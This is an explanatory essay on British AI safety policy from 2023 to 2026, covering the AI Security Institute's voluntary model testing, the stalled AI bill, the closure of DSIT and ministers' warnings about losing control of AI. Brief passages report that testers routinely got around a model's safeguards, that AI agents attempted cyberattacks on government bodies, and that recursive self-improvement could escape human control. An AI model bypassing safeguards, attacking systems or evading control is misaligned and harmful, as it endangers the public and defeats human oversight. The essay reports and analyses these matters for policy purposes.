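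The effect of the tests is less clear. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini Ultra test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks. In joint tests of a version of Claude, the British and American institutes found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. The British institute often did not publish its results or what the companies had done about them, citing security and intellectual property. Irving said that testers could not confidently rule out all risks, and that in a "purely voluntary regime" the institute had to preserve its relationships with the companies. Because the institute needed the companies' goodwill to test new models, it had a reason to be careful about criticising them.

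The Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, although the founding paper had already included both safety and security in its scope. In November 2025, Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* credited Britain with a significant contribution since Bletchley but said its policy had taken a sharp turn.

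Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question from January 2026 about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release. The questioner took it as given that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing or could access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aimed to publish results where possible.

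Secrecy about the details of a bioweapons test is easy to defend, but it is less clear what a company would lose if ministers confirmed that it had submitted a model already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed the testing of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they launched the models. Under Narayan's policy, companies that cooperate can say so publicly, and the government will not name those that refuse.

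## Labour's AI policy from 2024 to 2026

Labour took office in July 2024 with a plan to put the institute's testing on a legal footing. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers first planned a short AI bill that would have required those companies to submit their most advanced models for testing, whereas under Sunak's arrangement ministers had to ask for access.

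### A short bill that kept slipping

The King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful models but no specific bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would follow in 2025.

Eleni Courea reported in the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers were holding back the AI bill to stay close to Donald Trump's administration. Two weeks earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. Britain's refusal fits Courea's account, although the government said it had its own objections to the text.

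By June 2025 ministers wanted a larger bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyright material, and they had put it off to a later session of Parliament. Adding copyright probably made the delay worse, because the issue sets much of the AI industry against musicians, writers and publishers. A duty to submit models for testing is easier to legislate, since it affects a handful of companies, several of which already cooperate.

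Labour had a reasonable case for waiting to legislate. Most of the leading developers are American, and a British law that Washington disliked might have led them to delay releasing models in Britain or to cooperate only as much as required. But the voluntary arrangement was not secure either. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) disclosed that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to models before release. A British law would not have bound Washington, but ministers would not have had to rely on goodwill alone when negotiating.

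Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister on 22 June 2026 with no AI law in place. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) expected Andy Burnham to succeed him and to be less vocal on technology.

An index of bylines credits Stacey with two Guardian reports from the following month, one about Burnham's plan to abolish the technology department and one about a warning on AI from the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper. Searches found no independent page that names Stacey as the author of either, but other outlets confirm the events that both reports cover.

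### The end of the technology department

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in February 2023, was responsible for AI policy and the AI Security Institute. On 17 July 2026, the Financial Times broke the news of its likely closure, according to ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*. By the morning of 20 July, when Burnham took office, ISPreview's *Concern for Telecoms as New UK Prime Minister Scraps Tech Department* (2026) was pointing readers to reports in the Guardian and the Telegraph. The Guardian was therefore following up the Financial Times's story.

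The plan drew a backlash. Ingham (2026), in *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt*, quoted a letter to Burnham from the heads of two trade bodies, techUK and Startup Coalition, who called it "the wrong change at the wrong time". They valued the department as a "single front door" to government and feared that breaking it up would slow the institute's work. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, wrote that a reorganisation would waste the time of the most senior technology officials at a critical moment. Greenberg, in *Will Andy Burnham Scrap DSIT?*, also reported dismay among former prime ministers and among ministers from different parties. But Atif Syed, founder of Wootzano, told Ingham's readers in a LinkedIn comment that DSIT needed "a serious overhaul".

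Burnham went ahead on his first day. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet published two days later, lists the transfers. Science and innovation joined the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The culture department took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

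The early reports were right that DSIT would close, but less accurate about AI. Ingham, relaying the Financial Times, reported that DSIT's responsibilities would go to the business and culture departments. Greenberg relayed a plan for Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, to oversee public-sector AI instead of a minister, and wondered whether AI would soon lose its place in policy. Narayan, however, kept the AI brief. He works across DBIST and the Cabinet Office and attends Cabinet, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*.

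Ingham reported on 20 July that Burnham was already thought to be planning an AI minister at Cabinet level, so the critics' protests may not have secured the Cabinet seat.

### Was it a mistake?

The government justified the change by arguing that technology is not a separate sector, and that since every industry and public service depends on it, the departments in charge of them should handle it themselves. A Labour source had earlier told the Financial Times that technology policy needed to be "mainstreamed" and that DSIT had "not been firing on all cylinders". pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department* reported that Burnham saw merging business and science as a way to coordinate industrial strategy better. *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence think tank RUSI, identified another benefit, that a single department, culture, can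 lead on threats such as disinformation both online and offline.

Critics mostly objected to the disruption. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government called it short-termism to break up a department just after officials had done the hard work of establishing it. In the House of Lords, one peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time", and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that oversaw DSIT, worried that the departments that inherited its responsibilities "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

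Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, Onwurah's committee was still writing to three secretaries of state to ask where DSIT's teams would end up. UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) records that three ministers wrote to the committee about the changes on 8 September, and that a week later the committee took evidence from witnesses including one of the two signatories of the industry's letter.

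The critics probably have the better case on science funding and telecoms, because the disruption was immediate and the promised coordination may take years to appear. Their case is weaker on AI. In *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, Howse and Figueiredo (2026) observed that AI policy was moving closer to the centre of government even as responsibility for technology split three ways. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce at the centre, and by October it was chaired by Patrick Vallance, who had left government when DSIT closed.

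City AM's sources said the decision originated inside the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office then took over AI strategy and the institute, so its officials had an interest in the arguments for the change. That is a reason to wait for results before accepting those arguments, though they may be right.

### "An AI equivalent of Hiroshima"

Cooper gave the Guardian an interview to accompany an essay that Chatham House published on 6 July. *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026) quotes both. In the essay, Cooper argued that countries agreed on nuclear rules only after they had seen the bomb's power at Hiroshima, and wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act." She wanted the leading powers, including the United States and China, to agree on international guardrails. In the interview, she predicted that AI would be "the dominant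 foreign policy issue" of the next two years.

Cooper is mainly arguing that governments should write the rules before a disaster rather than after one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'* presented this as a warning about scale, saying that AI "could pose a Hiroshima-level threat to humanity" if countries failed to agree. That reading is understandable, since the comparison to Hiroshima implies a major disaster. But in the passages these outlets quote, Cooper does not estimate the likely damage or say how probable it is.

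In InternetUA's *Загроза десятиліття* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, she warns about hostile states, criminals, extremists and terrorists who would use AI against Britain. Machines escaping human control were not her main subject. She also named climate change, illegal migration and foreign interference in democracy as threats to security. *Britain's place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026) likewise begins with a "perfect storm" in which technological change is one element among several.

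The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than Cooper made it sound. Even after Hiroshima, it took until 1957 to set up the International Atomic Energy Agency and until 1968 to agree the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear controls also rely on tracking scarce materials. Training advanced AI takes a lot of computing power, which governments could in principle monitor, but a finished model is much easier to copy than a bomb. Narayan said in October that developers were distributing increasingly capable models openly and that no country could isolate itself from them.

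Cooper was also speaking for a government that would soon leave office. On 20 July Burnham made her health secretary and gave the Foreign Office to Ed Miliband, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Burnham still pursued her proposal after the move. At his first party conference as leader, he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to put AI "centre stage", with a "new global code" to follow.

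### From "doomerism" to a "dangerous tipping point"

Narayan's tone was calmer that autumn. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (1 October 2026) reported that he wanted a middle course between "doomerism" (roughly, expecting disaster) and "boomerism" (roughly, uncritical enthusiasm).

According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he argued against new legislation by claiming that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass people and perhaps escape their control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

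Lawyers whom Breese consulted disputed the legal part of this claim. John Buyers of the firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". The owners of unlicensed material may sue a developer that trains a model on it, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

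The Getty case also shows a larger gap in the argument, because even a real ban on training in Britain would not cover a model that a company trains in California and offers to British customers. The short bill of 2024 was meant for such models. Breese describes reports that American companies' AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

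On 12 October Narayan announced several measures against such risks. In two pilot programmes, government experts had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 collections of code in 18 departments, and he extended the work. He said officials were planning how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Ministers would consider changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to deal better with loss of control, for example by having organisations report near misses. They would also explore whether British expertise in hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their systems.

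The cyber defence programme was already running and had figures to report, but the rest was at an earlier stage. Narayan's statement opened with a promise to "establish a specialist capability" for AI incidents, but the detailed passage described "first steps" and developing plans. The planning involved the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and the institute, an early example of the coordination that critics of DSIT's closure had worried about.

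The same day, at Imperial College London, Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", an odd phrase from a minister who had just complained of doomerism and suggested that superintelligence was already illegal. He also took loss of control seriously in his measures, so his complaint was perhaps more about the mood in Westminster than the risk itself.

Burnham went much further on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), published on 4 December, summarised him as warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. The official account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), specifies that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems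 build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, and people can no longer fully understand the result or be sure of controlling it. He called this a "dangerous tipping point" but did not say that it had arrived. The official account does not mention extinction.

Cooper had mostly described people using AI as a weapon, but five months later the prime minister was mainly concerned about whether people would stay in charge of it. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and the institute had briefed him in a letter that he asked it to publish. A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had probably made possible, made his warning more immediate.

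He proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services.

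In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Getting both on board would be difficult. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the statement on testing, and Courea's report suggests that by 2025 British ministers were adjusting their plans to suit Washington.

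### Where the AI bill stands

As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced an AI bill or given a date for one, but it has not formally dropped the idea. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his Imperial speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but named no law on frontier models.

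In that speech he also offered a better defence of the delay than the copyright one. Early laws to protect children in British mills achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them, and that began to change when Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. On this view, a country should build expertise before it writes more rules, and Britain has done so with the institute's hundred or more specialists. But an Act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors the right to enter the mills, while the institute can examine a model only if the company agrees.

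On 30 November, the only bill Burnham promised to pass was the cyber security bill. It tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers plan an amendment that would commit them to reviewing whether the rules should also cover government services. They have not described any provision that would require AI developers to submit models for testing. On testing, Burnham asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help.
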